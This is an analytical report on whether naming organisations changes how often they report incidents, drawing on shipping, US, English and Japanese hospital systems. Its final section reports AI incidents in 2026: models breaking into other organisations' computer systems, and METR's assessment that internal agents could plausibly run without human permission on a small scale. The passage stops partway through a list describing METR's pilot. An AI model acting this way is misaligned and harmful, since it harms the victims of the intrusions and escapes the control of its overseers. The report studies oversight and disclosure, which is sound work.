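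The Nautical Institute runs a confidential scheme, the Mariners' Alerting and Reporting Scheme (MARS), and publishes accounts of accidents and near misses without identifying the ships. The Nordic database ForeSea is more like IMCA's scheme, because shipping companies contribute reports from their own safety systems and other companies read them with the names removed. The reports it receives are therefore better evidence of companies' willingness to report than those sent to CHIRP or MARS, though one would still need to estimate how many events the companies kept back.

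### Accidents missing from official records

Under-reporting is also common where the law requires companies to report and the authorities know which ship is involved. Researchers have measured it with the two-database method.

Hassel and his colleagues compared records from 2005 to 2009 in a commercial database, IHS Fairplay, with records from maritime authorities in eight countries. They matched the records by hand and applied several versions of the method, along with calculations that allowed for information sharing between officials and the database. According to Sormunen, Hänninen and Kujala's summary, the estimated share of accidents reported to the flag state ranged from 13% to 94% for Denmark, Norway and Sweden. With a range this wide, the effect of a policy could be hard to detect even if it halved or doubled the reporting rate.

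A narrower study by Psarros and colleagues (2010) covered about a decade of accidents to tankers registered in Norway. According to Sormunen and colleagues, it found that the Norwegian Maritime Directorate had recorded at most 41% of them and the commercial database, then called Lloyd's Register Fairplay, at most 30%. If the two sources were independent, about 41% of the accidents (59% × 70%) were in neither. That is probably a lower limit, because such sources are seldom independent.

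Many fires and explosions are missing too, although they are hard to overlook. A paper submitted to the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, describes a 2009 study by Thomas and Skjong of Norwegian-flagged ships. The commercial database held records of 26 fires and explosions, and the Norwegian authority's database held records of 50. The commercial database therefore contained at most 52% of the known cases, even if all 26 were also among the 50. This figure doesn't assume the databases were independent, and it leaves out any cases that neither recorded. Thomas and Skjong estimated that only about 30% were reported.

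Gaps like these can distort safety policy. *Evaluating Differences between Maritime Accident Databases* (Dugan and Utne, 2023) notes that the IMO's method for assessing new safety rules relies on accident statistics.

None of these studies compares named with anonymised reporting. They show that many incidents go unreported even when the law requires a report, but not how much of this is due to fear of publicity. Their rates also can't be compared with the rough estimate of a fifth for IMCA, which covers minor faults as well as accidents.

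### Where reports get lost

*Mapping accident reporting procedures in the maritime transportation sector*, a study based on interviews about Norwegian rules, describes reporting as a chain. The crew and captain are usually the first to know about an accident. They tell the shipowner, who reports it to the flag state. A report can get lost at either step, although traffic controllers or rescue centres sometimes detect the accident themselves.

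Withholding company names mainly affects how many reports owners pass on to an outside scheme. Suppose, for illustration, that crews tell owners about 50% of near misses and owners pass on 20% of those. The scheme then receives 10% of all near misses. If anonymity doubled the share that owners pass on to 40%, the scheme would receive 20%, but crews would still not tell owners about half of all near misses.

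In an article for CHIRP, Captain James Foong, who commands container ships, lists reasons crews don't report incidents: fear of blame, fear of being misunderstood, tiredness with paperwork and a belief that reporting changes nothing. He says junior officers hesitate to speak up, while senior officers may worry about how a near miss reflects on their command. He also blames companies that threaten disciplinary action before asking why something happened, because crews then delay their reports or leave things out. Foong is a volunteer ambassador for CHIRP and writes from experience, not from a survey. He doesn't list publicity for the company as a reason, and withholding its name would solve none of the problems he describes.

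The fear of retaliation has some basis. Crew members on a 24-metre vessel told CHIRP that the captain, who also owned the vessel, had dismissed them without notice after they complained directly to him about mould, a spider infestation and missing life jackets. A confidential scheme could have helped only if they had used it before going to him.

Companies have their own reasons for silence, and fear for their reputation is only one of those on Hassel's list.

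IMCA's scheme could help separate the two steps, because many operators also use its form for internal reports. If these operators disclosed how many forms their crews completed each year, IMCA could calculate the share that the operators forwarded. That share would measure the operators' willingness to report separately from that of their crews.

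## US hospitals: confidential reporting and public naming

In American hospitals, as on ships, an incident usually reaches an outside body only if staff report it and managers then forward it. Most hospital executives who answered a survey in 2002 and 2003 expected public reporting to make their own staff report less, and more than 80% wanted hospitals' names kept confidential. Federal inspectors later found that most incidents never reach managers. They estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm suffered in October 2008 by patients on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65.

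### What hospital leaders expected

In *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems*, Weissman, Annas and colleagues (2005) asked hospital chief executives and chief operating officers about naming organisations as well as individuals, which few other studies have done. They chose hospitals at random from six states with three kinds of law. Massachusetts and Colorado required hospitals to report errors and made some of the information public. Pennsylvania and Florida required reports but kept them confidential, and Georgia and Texas had no mandatory system, according to HealthDay's *Many Hospital Execs Oppose Mandatory Error Reporting* (2005). Of the 320 hospitals, 203 (63%) replied.

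The researchers asked what effects a mandatory system without confidentiality would have and which names the state should release. They also described hypothetical injuries and asked whether the hospital would report each one to the state or tell the patient.

| Executives' answer | Share |
|---|---|
| A mandatory, non-confidential system would discourage reports to the hospital's own internal system | 69% |
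| It would encourage lawsuits | 79% |
| It would have no effect on patient safety, or a negative one | 73% |
| The names of both the hospital and the professionals involved should stay confidential | More than 80% |
| Our hospital would report an incident involving serious injury to the state | More than 90% |

The 69% were predicting how nurses and doctors would behave inside the hospital, not saying that they themselves would stop reporting to the state. The question also did not separate publicity for the hospital from publicity for its staff, so some executives may have been thinking of a surgeon who did not want her name in the newspaper. The executives preferred to keep the hospital's name confidential, but a hospital could dislike being named and still file every report the law requires.

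Even in states that already had public disclosure, only 22% of executives were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. If each group supplied about a third of the replies, that is roughly 15 executives, compared with three or four in each of the other groups. Weissman told HealthDay that executives seemed to accept the laws as they became familiar with them, perhaps because the lawsuits they feared had not happened. It may also have been easier for legislators to pass disclosure laws in states where hospitals already resisted them less.

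The hypothetical cases come closer to measuring an organisation's willingness to report. Leaders in states with confidential systems said they were more likely to report certain incidents than leaders in states with public ones, according to a trade summary, *Mandatory error reporting systems concern hospitals*. But the states' laws may have differed in which injuries they covered, and executives had little reason to say they would report minor injuries if their state did not ask about them. Far fewer executives would report a moderate or minor injury than a serious one, even when they would have told the patient, so they were apparently less comfortable with the state knowing than the patient.

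These answers are all predictions by people with an interest in the outcome. Weissman thought many of their fears might be groundless. He cited research at the University of Michigan and in the federal hospitals for veterans, where greater openness about errors had coincided with fewer lawsuits and lower payouts. But being open with an injured patient differs from publishing a list of hospitals, so that research is better evidence against the fear of lawsuits than against the fear of publicity.

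### Minnesota names hospitals and Pennsylvania does not

Minnesota requires hospitals and licensed surgical centres to report 29 kinds of serious event, such as operations on the wrong body part, and to analyse the causes. Anyone can look up a facility's events on a state website, according to the Minnesota Department of Health's *Adverse Health Events Chartbook* (2026). Local newspapers use the site. The Free Press in Mankato wrote that the town's Mayo Clinic hospital had reported 15 events in the year to October 2024, one of them potentially criminal. The hospital did not respond to the paper's request for comment.

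Minnesota's hospitals have kept reporting adverse events even though they are publicly named. They reported about 350 events a year before and during the pandemic, more than 500 in 2021 and 572 in 2022, according to FOX 9's *MDH says patient safety improving in Minnesota hospitals despite adverse health events*. The count reached 624 in the year to October 2024 and fell to 589 in the following 12 months.

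This is weak evidence about willingness to report, because Minnesota has published the events since the system began, leaving no earlier period without names for comparison. The rise after 2020 may reflect more harm, better recognition of harm or both. Some events are also hard to hide, such as surgery on the wrong knee, which the patient will notice. Pressure ulcers, the largest category, are easier to overlook or record as something milder.

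Since June 2004, Pennsylvania hospitals have had to report both "serious events", which harmed a patient, and "incidents", which could have. The Patient Safety Authority, a state agency, collects the reports and publishes statewide figures and lessons without naming the hospitals. Its *Annual Report* describes Pennsylvania as the only state that requires reports of safety events, however minor. Weissman and colleagues finished their survey before this system began, so the Pennsylvania executives they surveyed were describing an earlier system.

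Kepner and Jones (2026), in *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025*, counted 326,672 reports to the authority in 2025, of which 96% were incidents and 4% were serious events.

| | Minnesota | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| What facilities must report | 29 kinds of serious event | Events that harmed a patient or could have |
| What the public sees | Events at each named facility | Statewide figures and analysis |
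| Reports in the latest 12 months | 589 | 326,672 |
| Serious events among them | 589 | About 13,100 |

Pennsylvania's total is about 550 times Minnesota's, but very little of that gap can be due to confidentiality. Counting only Pennsylvania's serious events reduces the ratio to about 22, and adjusting for its population, which is more than twice Minnesota's, reduces it to about 10. The two states also define "serious" differently. Complications of procedures, treatments and tests make up 55% of Pennsylvania's serious events, and a known complication of surgery need not be on Minnesota's list. Without these complications, the ratio per inhabitant falls to between four and five, and the remaining events still include injuries too slight for Minnesota to count.

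A fairer comparison would take one event that both states define the same way, such as an instrument left inside a patient, and divide each state's count by its number of operations. Even then, a higher rate in Pennsylvania could mean worse surgery or more honest reporting.

Neither state changed its policy on names, so their trends are also weak evidence about the effect of anonymity. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *Pennsylvania's patient safety database tops 300,000 reports, a first in 2024*, Pennsylvania's reports rose by 9.5% in 2024, and the authority's director, Regina Hoffman, welcomed the rise as a sign of a culture that supports safety. In 2025 reports rose by another 3.6%, while the hospitals' preliminary reporting rate fell from 32.5 to 32.0 per 1,000 patient days. Kepner and Jones counted reports by the date of submission but calculated rates by the date of the event,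 and they warn that such changes may come from variation in reporting. Minnesota's figures will also be hard to compare, because the state is moving to calendar years and its latest reporting period covers almost 15 months. At an unchanged rate of 589 a year, that period would contain about 730 events.

### What the 2005 Act protects

In the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress offered hospitals confidentiality rather than anonymity for their reports. Under the Act, hospitals can voluntarily send reports to patient safety organisations, outside bodies that analyse reports from many hospitals and send back recommendations.

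Under the Act, litigants generally cannot obtain the material that a hospital prepares for this purpose or use it in court, and journalists cannot get it through freedom-of-information requests. A narrow exception covers evidence of a crime. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses the material in breach of the Act can be fined. A hospital may not retaliate against an employee for reporting in good faith.

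The Act does not make the underlying facts confidential. A patient's medical record remains available in a lawsuit, and the hospital must still file any report its state requires. A hospital in Minnesota could therefore send a confidential analysis of a fatal medication error to a patient safety organisation while the state published the death under the hospital's name.

As in IMCA's shipping scheme, the organisation itself decides whether to share its reports. American Medical News (2009) reported that the federal government had certified 20 patient safety organisations by early 2009, and that a researcher who co-wrote a national survey of hospital reporting systems predicted reporting would increase over time. The survey ran from September 2005 to January 2006 and was meant as a baseline for judging the law. Press Ganey, a company that runs one of these organisations, based its 2026 report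 on 870,733 safety events from 194 health systems.

That is a lot of sharing, but we cannot tell from it how much the Act added. Hospitals already had internal reporting systems and may have forwarded reports they would have collected anyway. They also gained secrecy, protection in court and expert advice all at once, much as American airlines did when they pooled their data.

The Act's secrecy limits what the government can measure. In 2023 federal inspectors asked hospitals about 79 incidents that the hospitals knew of but did not have to report to outside authorities. The hospitals had voluntarily reported seven. Because the Act protects information sent to patient safety organisations, that figure excludes any reports they made to those organisations, and the true share is unknown.

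### Harm that hospitals never recorded

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), measured under-reporting without relying on anyone's willingness to report. Inspectors started with a random sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened the patients' records for signs of harm, and physicians reviewed the suspicious cases. They identified 302 events, ranging from temporary injuries to deaths.

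The inspectors then asked each hospital whether its incident reporting system had recorded the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, of which their systems had recorded 40. The systems had recorded two of the 18 most serious events, which ended in death or permanent disability.

For each missing event, the inspectors asked hospital administrators why staff had not reported it. In 62% of all events, staff had probably not thought there was anything to report, for example because the harm was a known side effect or nobody had made an obvious mistake. Another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported, and administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would report them. None of the hospitals gave staff a list of events they had to report.

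Fear of exposure is not among these reasons, but they came from administrators, and a nurse who kept quiet for fear of her manager would probably not have told him so. *Duke Surgery Patient Safety*, an article about software for anonymous reporting in a surgical department, attributes grave under-reporting to systems that identify staff and so invite blame. Both explanations may be right, but for different events. Fear is a plausible reason for not reporting a wrong dose, but a less likely one for not reporting catheter-related harm such as infections, which many staff regard as routine. Staff reported only one of the 17 catheter-related events in the sample.

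HHS OIG acknowledged that hospitals may also have withheld existing reports from the inspectors because of concerns about confidentiality and liability. If they did, the true share captured was higher than 14%.

A companion memo, HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012), examined whether hospitals had reported the same 293 events to state authorities. States required reports for 35 of the events, and hospitals had reported three. Hospitals' internal systems had captured only one of the other 32, so forwarding every required event in those systems would have added just one report.

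This means that hiding hospitals' names could have achieved little by making managers more willing to forward reports. Anonymity could have done more if the executives in the 2005 survey were right that publicity also discourages staff from reporting. But all three reported events came from Pennsylvania, where reporting was confidential, and the memo lists 21 events that hospitals there should have reported. The reporting rate was therefore 14%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 36% because there were so few cases. Pennsylvania's system was confidential and received a very large number of reports, but most of the harmful events still went unreported.

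HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 patients who left hospital in October 2018. It published the results in *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* and a companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025).

| | Patients discharged in October 2008 | Patients discharged in October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm events for which hospitals answered | 293 | 266 |
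| Events that hospitals had captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Captured events that a state required hospitals to report | 4 | 8 |
| Of these, events that hospitals reported to the state | 3 | 1 |

In the second study, hospitals missed 49% of events, and inspectors could not tell whether they had captured another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The improvement since 2008 is probably real, but it is poor evidence that staff had become more willing to report, because the second study counted other kinds of surveillance as well as incident reports. Hospitals had most often found the events they captured by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%), and both methods can find harm that nobody has chosen to report.

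Hospitals in the second study were also less reliable at reporting the events they knew about to state and federal agencies. They reported one of the eight captured events that states required them to report. The federal agency that runs Medicare requires reports of certain infections and can cut payments to hospitals that fail to report. It received four of the nine reports it should have.

The unreported state events included two that contributed to patients' deaths and two that caused permanent harm. The one event that a hospital reported was a permanent brain injury, so hospitals had reported one of the five very serious injuries they knew about. In the 2005 survey, more than 90% of executives had said that their hospital would report an incident involving serious injury. The contrast is a good reason not to treat stated intentions as forecasts, although five cases from another decade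 cannot prove the executives wrong.

Concern for reputation may explain some of this non-reporting, but the hospitals gave more ordinary reasons. Some had wrongly concluded that an infection did not meet the federal criteria, and others could not establish whether anyone had filed a report. The inspectors counted "don't know" as unreported, so poor record-keeping may account for part of the gap. Clearer definitions would help with these cases. HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies align their definitions, but its website lists the recommendation as not yet implemented.

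The inspectors did not compare states that name hospitals with states that keep names confidential, and eight events would have been too few for that comparison. But if a state began or stopped naming hospitals, reviewers could apply the same method to a sample of patient records from before and after the change, and calculate what share of the reportable harm was reported to the state. That would separate a change in reporting from a change in harm, which is not possible with Minnesota's or Pennsylvania's counts.

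### Anonymous and confidential reports from staff

Controlled studies of reporting in medicine are scarce. *Interventions to increase clinical incident reporting in health care* (Parmelli and colleagues, 2012), a Cochrane review, looked for trials and other controlled studies of ways to make clinicians report more. It found four that met its standards and concluded that they were too limited to guide practice. The review therefore gives no reliable estimate of how much anonymity adds, even for individual reporters. Hospitals adopted anonymity without good trials, but the lack of trials doesn't show that it fails.

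A study of family doctors' practices in Colorado comes closer to a comparison. *Event reporting to a primary care patient safety reporting system* (Fernald and colleagues, 2004) describes a voluntary scheme that let staff choose between an anonymous form and a confidential one. Over two years, the 33 participating practices, with 475 clinicians and staff, sent 708 reports.

Staff used the confidential form for 66% of the reports, or about 470, and the anonymous form for the other 240 or so. Most reports therefore came from people who were willing to identify themselves to the researchers, although they could have reported anonymously. The researchers followed up 84% of the confidential reports that interested them within their 10-day limit. Confidential reports were also significantly more likely to contain enough information to classify the error.

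The researchers did not assign the forms at random, so the confidential reports may have contained better information partly because of who chose that form or which errors they described. Someone reporting a colleague's dangerous mistake may have picked the anonymous form and left out details on purpose. It is also unclear how many of the 240 anonymous reports the scheme would have received if it had offered only confidentiality. If most would not have been submitted, the scheme would have lost up to a third of its reports, including perhaps the most sensitive ones.

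The reporters also had unusually little to fear from the researchers who received their reports. The researchers could not dismiss or fine them, and the same is true of NASA and the pilots who report to it. The reporters worked in practices that had volunteered for the project. Staff who report to a hospital manager or a state regulator might choose differently.

This result is useful to organisations because it shows that a recipient who knows the source can get better information. But Fernald and colleagues varied only what the recipient knew about the individual reporter. They did not publish the names of some practices and withhold others, so the study cannot show whether practice owners or hospital managers would have released fewer reports if the public could see where they came from.

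## National hospital systems in England and Japan

In 2009 England began publishing the number of incident reports from each hospital trust by name, and told the public that a high number was a good sign. Japan began a system for investigating unexpected deaths in 2015 and does not publish the hospitals' names. English health organisations sent about 2.4 million reports in 2021–22, while Japanese hospitals report fewer than 400 deaths a year. Naming explains very little of this gap, because England collects reports of almost any event that could have harmed a patient, while Japan's system covers only a narrow class of deaths.

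### How England published its trusts' reports

The National Patient Safety Agency (NPSA), a public body, set up the National Reporting and Learning System (NRLS) in 2003. Public bodies called trusts run hospitals and other services in the National Health Service (NHS). Staff usually described an incident in their trust's software, and the trust uploaded the record. According to the NRLS *Quarterly Data Summary* (2009), 99% of reports arrived this way in early 2009. The rest came through an online form that allowed anonymity, but most of the staff who used it chose to share their report with their employer.

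On 10 March 2009 the agency published the first incident figures for each trust. They showed the number, type and severity of incidents but gave no details of individual ones, according to Digital Health's *Trust incident reports published* (2009).

The National Patient Safety Agency presented a high reporting rate as an achievement. A sample of its *Organisation Patient Safety Incident Report* ranks a trust's rate against those of 46 large hospital organisations under the heading "Are you actively encouraging reporting of incidents?" An editorial in HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, said it was hard to tell good trusts from bad ones in such a league table.

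Trusts that reported few incidents drew criticism. In the first release, 32 of 391 organisations had reported nothing or too little to include, according to BBC News' *Better NHS safety reporting call*. The Healthcare Commission, which then inspected the NHS, wanted other regulators to follow up trusts with few reports, according to Digital Health's *Report shows flaws in safety reporting* (2009). A trust that worried about its reputation therefore had a reason to report more.

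### Reports before and after March 2009

Reporting was already growing quickly before the agency named anyone. The table gives the median number of reports per 1,000 admissions at acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The figures up to 2008 come from the National Reporting and Learning System, and the last one comes from Howell and colleagues' 2015 study, discussed below.

| Period | All acute trusts | Lowest-reporting quarter | Highest-reporting quarter |
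|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 18.8 | 1.9 | 32.1 |
| 2006–07 | 44.9 | 15.2 | 74.4 |
| 2007–08 | 48.2 | 23.8 | 72.9 |
| *Naming begins, March 2009* | | | |
| 2011 | 58.7 | – | – |

The median more than doubled in the two years to 2007–08, then rose 22% by 2011. Much of the early growth probably came from trusts getting used to a new system. The later rise is consistent with a benefit from naming, but it could also be the end of the same trend, and the 2011 figure excludes specialist hospitals.

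The second release, in October 2009, covered incidents between October 2008 and March 2009. The number of reported incidents was 12% higher than in the previous six months, and 98% of English trusts had taken part, according to Digital Health's *Better reporting drives incident numbers* (2009). All but the last three weeks of the period covered came before the first release, but trusts could still upload older incidents after their own figures were published, so the first release may have prompted some to catch up.

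Reports rose from 250,059 in the first three months of 2009 to about 620,000 in the same months of 2022. There was no drop like the one in Denmark, where reports halved after disclosure. But the agency named all trusts at once, so there are no unnamed trusts to compare them with.

General practices were outside the named tables and reported few incidents. *Is the future of general practice safe for patients?* puts their total at 8,383 in the year to September 2017, or about one per practice. But practices also saw far fewer seriously ill patients than hospitals did, and most lacked the software that hospitals used for reporting. Staff in London told interviewers they had too little time to report. These other differences could explain the whole gap in reporting between practices and hospitals.

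Reports peaked every May and November, when trusts uploaded large batches close to the cut-off dates for the published statistics, according to NHS England's *NRLS national patient safety incident reports* (2022). In May 2022 the system received 276,300 reports, compared with 200,064 in April and 183,903 in June. This shows that managers cared about the published figures, but it doesn't show how many incidents their staff were willing to record.

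### Do hospitals that report more provide safer care?

The agency's case for praising high numbers of reports rested partly on a study of the system's early data. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, followed reports from English acute hospitals over 18 months. Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture in the NHS staff survey and had better ratings for risk management. Their death rates, adjusted for the kinds of patient they treated, were not lower.

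Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) repeated the exercise in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, using data from after the naming began. They found almost no correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate (−0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1), and no significant link with patient satisfaction. They concluded that reporting rates should not be used to judge hospital safety, although the health regulator was already looking at them.

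Their abstract also says that hospitals with more reports had fewer legal claims. The tables do not support this, since the correlation was −0.15 and could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.12).

Howell and colleagues found that reporting rates were slightly higher at trusts where staff said their employer encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), told them about incidents (0.23), gave feedback on changes (0.20) or treated reports confidentially (0.17). Rates were slightly lower where staff said the trust punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). The study tested nine survey questions, and only the result for encouragement remains statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Every trust's name was public, so the study cannot show how hiding the names would have affected reporting.

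Ranking trusts by their total number of reports also gives them a reason to report harmless events, which are more common and less embarrassing than harmful ones. Each report counts once, whether it concerns a death or a missing form. Leicester City primary care trust reported almost nine times the average for similar trusts after employing two people to persuade clinicians to report, according to HSJ.

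In 2007–08, high reporters seem to have differed mainly in how many minor events they recorded. Severe harm and death made up 0.51% of reports in the highest-reporting quarter of acute trusts and 1.07% in the lowest-reporting quarter. Multiplying these shares by the reporting rates gives about 0.37 serious reports per 1,000 admissions in the highest quarter and 0.25 in the lowest. The highest quarter sent three times as many reports per admission overall, but only about one and a half times as many serious ones. The ranking rewarded this pattern but did not create it, because the figures predate the naming.

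Reports of harmless events are useful, but they are weak evidence of whether a hospital would disclose a serious failing. According to Howell and colleagues, a 2007 review of case notes at an English hospital by Sari and colleagues found that the national system captured only 5% of errors that caused harm. Repeating that review after 2009 would have shown whether naming had raised the share of harmful errors that were reported, and not just the number of reports.

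### The system that replaced it

NHS England, which took over the statistics, closed the old system in June 2024 and replaced it with Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* describes a service that receives records immediately, without the old system's batch uploads. Providers' contracts require them to connect to it, but recording remains largely voluntary except for deaths and severe harm.

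NHS England paused publication of its official statistics after October 2022 and resumed it in April 2025. Reports still rose 17% during the pause, from about 214,000 a month in the second half of 2022 to about 250,000 a month in the second half of 2024. Trusts kept reporting even though there was no new official ranking in which they could improve their position. But they probably expected publication to resume, and automatic transfer made reporting easier.

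The share of reports that involved no physical harm also fell, from 70.6% under the old system to 64.3% in the second half of 2024, or to about 67% if reports that gave no degree of harm are counted as harmless. Monthly reports of moderate harm rose by 89%, and reports of deaths more than doubled. NHS England considers a real increase in harm unlikely. Its possible explanations include inexperienced users, less checking before submission and a lower priority for harmless events. Another possible explanation is that trusts stopped padding their totals once the rankings lapsed.

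### Named errors and unnamed investigations

In December 2013 England also began publishing "never events" for each named hospital trust. These are serious errors that should not happen if staff follow the preventive procedures. Until then the public had seen only annual national totals, according to NHS England's *Detailed data on “never events” will help NHS care become even safer* (2013). No trust could present a high number of never events as a sign of good culture, so this change is closer to Denmark's than the 2009 releases were. But the count alone would not show whether trusts had become less willing to report.

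England's national health investigator leaves hospitals' names out of its reports. The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB) worked under ministerial directions from 2016 that protected witnesses' identities and evidence from outside disclosure in most circumstances, according to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). The *Health and Care Act 2022* (2022) put this protection into statute for HSIB's successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB). The Act bars HSSIB and people connected with it from disclosing material they hold for an investigation, unless an exception applies.

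According to HSSIB's *How we investigate*, anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses protected material commits an offence, and HSSIB's reports are not usually admissible in court. *Sharing information* lists exceptions that include serious and continuing safety risks, the investigation of crimes and orders from the High Court. HSSIB may also publish protected material in a final report if it judges that the benefit to patients outweighs the risk of deterring future witnesses.

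HSSIB's investigation reports name neither staff nor healthcare organisations, according to its *Information for NHS and healthcare staff*. Britain's marine investigators protect testimony but name the ship. Comparing how freely witnesses speak to the two bodies might show whether naming the ship or hospital matters once testimony has legal protection, but ships and hospitals differ in so many other ways that the answer would be doubtful. HSSIB's practice, like that of other official investigators, is only indirect evidence about willingness to report.

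### Japan's investigation system for unexpected deaths

Japan's Medical Accident Investigation System began in October 2015. The reporting duty, as printed in 日本医療安全調査機構's *医療事故調査・支援センター 2025年 年報*, the annual report of the organisation that runs the central body, falls on the head of each hospital, clinic or maternity home. The head must report a death or stillbirth without delay if it meets two conditions:

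- Care provided by the institution's staff caused it, or may have caused it.
- The head of the institution did not foresee it.

The hospital then conducts its own investigation of the death and sends its findings to the Medical Accident Investigation and Support Center. The centre analyses findings from many hospitals and publishes recommendations without naming the hospitals. It based its first set, in March 2017, on ten deaths linked to catheters in large veins, according to *The risk of fatal bleeding complications in jugular catheterization*. Relatives or the hospital can also ask the centre to investigate a reported death. By the end of March 2025, relatives had requested 234 of the centre's 288 investigations.

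Before the system began, officials expected roughly 1,300 to 2,000 reports a year. In recent years, hospitals have sent at most about a quarter of that.

| Period | Reports | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2015 | 81 | – |
| 2016–2017 | 776 | 388 |
| 2018–2019 | 750 | 375 |
| 2020–2021 | 641 | 321 |
| 2022–2023 | 661 | 331 |
| January 2024 – March 2025 | 429 | 343 |

The shortfall does not measure under-reporting, because the forecast was a guess about a new category of death. But reports fell by 17% between the first two full years and 2020–21, although one might have expected growing familiarity to raise them, as it had in England. The pandemic may have contributed to the fall by reducing the number of operations.

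The definition gives the director wide discretion. Bleeding is a known complication of putting a catheter into a vein in the neck. One director may regard a death from it as foreseen and not report it, while another may report a similar death because nobody expected it in that patient. Both can believe they are following the law, so some missing reports may result from different readings of the rule rather than concealment.

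Relatives often question these decisions. In February and March 2025 they made 187 enquiries to the centre, 169 of them about whether a case was reportable. Hospitals reported 56 deaths in the same two months. Some enquiries concerned cases from before 2015 or patients who survived, so the total is not a count of hidden accidents.

Fear of legal action is another explanation. Starkey and Maeda (2010), in *Doctor as criminal*, found that Japan often handled fatal medical errors through the criminal courts. Doctors' reports of patient deaths to the police rose by about 19 a year between 1998 and 2008. Directors who remember that period may hesitate to record a death as an accident. *Medical Accident Investigation System of Japan in Malpractice Litigation* discusses the system in light of draft World Health Organization guidelines, which list freedom from reprisals among seven features of a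 successful reporting system.

Withholding the hospital's name does little to reduce this fear, because the relatives, the people most likely to sue, already know where the patient died. A report also commits the hospital to an investigation that may produce findings against it. Anonymity keeps the hospital's name from newspapers and future patients, but Japan has never published the names, so nobody knows how many reports it would lose if it did.

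### Japan's programme for near misses and adverse events

Since October 2004, Japan has run a separate programme through the Japan Council for Quality Health Care, an accreditation body. The programme collects reports of near misses and adverse events, including those that patients survive, and publishes cases without identifying the hospital. The health ministry (厚生労働省) notice *医療事故情報収集等事業 2025年年報の公表について* (2026) gives the programme's purpose as sharing useful information among hospitals and informing the public.

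Participation in Japan's reporting programme is compulsory for certain large hospitals, such as university and national hospitals, and voluntary for others. At the end of 2021, 1,575 institutions were registered, about 20% of Japan's hospitals, and 273 of those registered were required to take part, according to *Analysis of adverse events related to extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*. The programme received 4,674 reports of adverse events that year. The investigation system, which covers every hospital in the country, was receiving about 320 reports a year.

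Both systems withhold hospitals' names, so anonymity cannot explain why one receives about 15 times as many reports as the other. The wider definition explains at least part of the difference, since most adverse events are not fatal. The near-miss programme also depends less on one person's judgement of what was foreseeable, and does not require the hospital to open a statutory investigation. According to *Patient safety management systems and activities related to promoting voluntary in-hospital reporting*, the council sends hospitals monthly safety alerts based on the reports. Participants therefore regularly see that the reports have some use.

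The two Japanese systems could help to measure under-reporting. The bodies that run them know which hospital sent each report, and 273 hospitals must report to both. If the bodies matched their records of deaths, they could count those that hospitals had reported as adverse events but that were missing from the investigation system. Reviewers could then check which of those deaths met that system's narrower definition.

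### Comparing the two countries

| | England's NRLS | Japan's investigation system | Japan's near-miss programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is reportable | Events that harmed a patient or could have | Deaths and stillbirths linked to care that the director did not foresee | Adverse events and near misses |
| Duty to report | Largely voluntary | Compulsory for all institutions | Compulsory for 273 hospitals in 2021 |
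| What the public sees | Number of reports from each named trust | National figures and lessons | Cases and figures without hospitals' names |
| Reports | 2,364,869 in 2021–22 | 641 in 2020–21 | 4,674 adverse events in 2021 |

The English total comes from NHS England's *NRLS organisation patient safety incident reports* (2022), which warns that a rise in reports generally reflects a better reporting culture and should not be read as a change in safety.

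Comparing only deaths narrows the gap but doesn't make the systems equivalent. English organisations recorded an average of 558 fatal incidents a month between January 2021 and September 2023, or about 6,700 a year. That is about 20 times Japan's figure, though England has less than half Japan's population. But England's incident categories include self-harm and infections caught in hospital, and staff can record a death without a director first deciding that it was unforeseen.

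Reporting also had different consequences in the two countries. An English trust that reported one more incident moved up a ranking that its regulator watched, and the public learned nothing about the incident. A Japanese hospital that reports a death gains no public credit and has to begin an investigation. England's approach is evidence that organisations will tolerate, and may even seek, publicity for how much they report, but it does not show that they would accept publicity for a particular death.

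Japan could not easily copy the English ranking for its investigation system. A Japanese hospital sends a report about once every 25 years on average, so at least 95% of hospitals would show a zero in any given year. Publishing a count of one for a named hospital would in effect make its accident public, since local people could probably work out which death it was.

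## AI incidents in 2026: anonymous sharing and named disclosure

In early 2026 four AI developers gave METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, private information about how their models behaved. Before publication, each company could have its name removed from what it had shared. METR's public list of incidents has 44 entries, and companies shared only two of them anonymously. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic admitted under their own names that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, while two of OpenAI's cases became public first through a victim and the press. Nobody knows how many incidents the companies kept to themselves, so a reporting rate cannot be calculated from METR's list or the named disclosures.

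### The terms of the pilot

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR assessed whether the AI agents used inside these companies (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down.

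The exercise had four steps:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish. It could have a fact removed or have its name taken off it.
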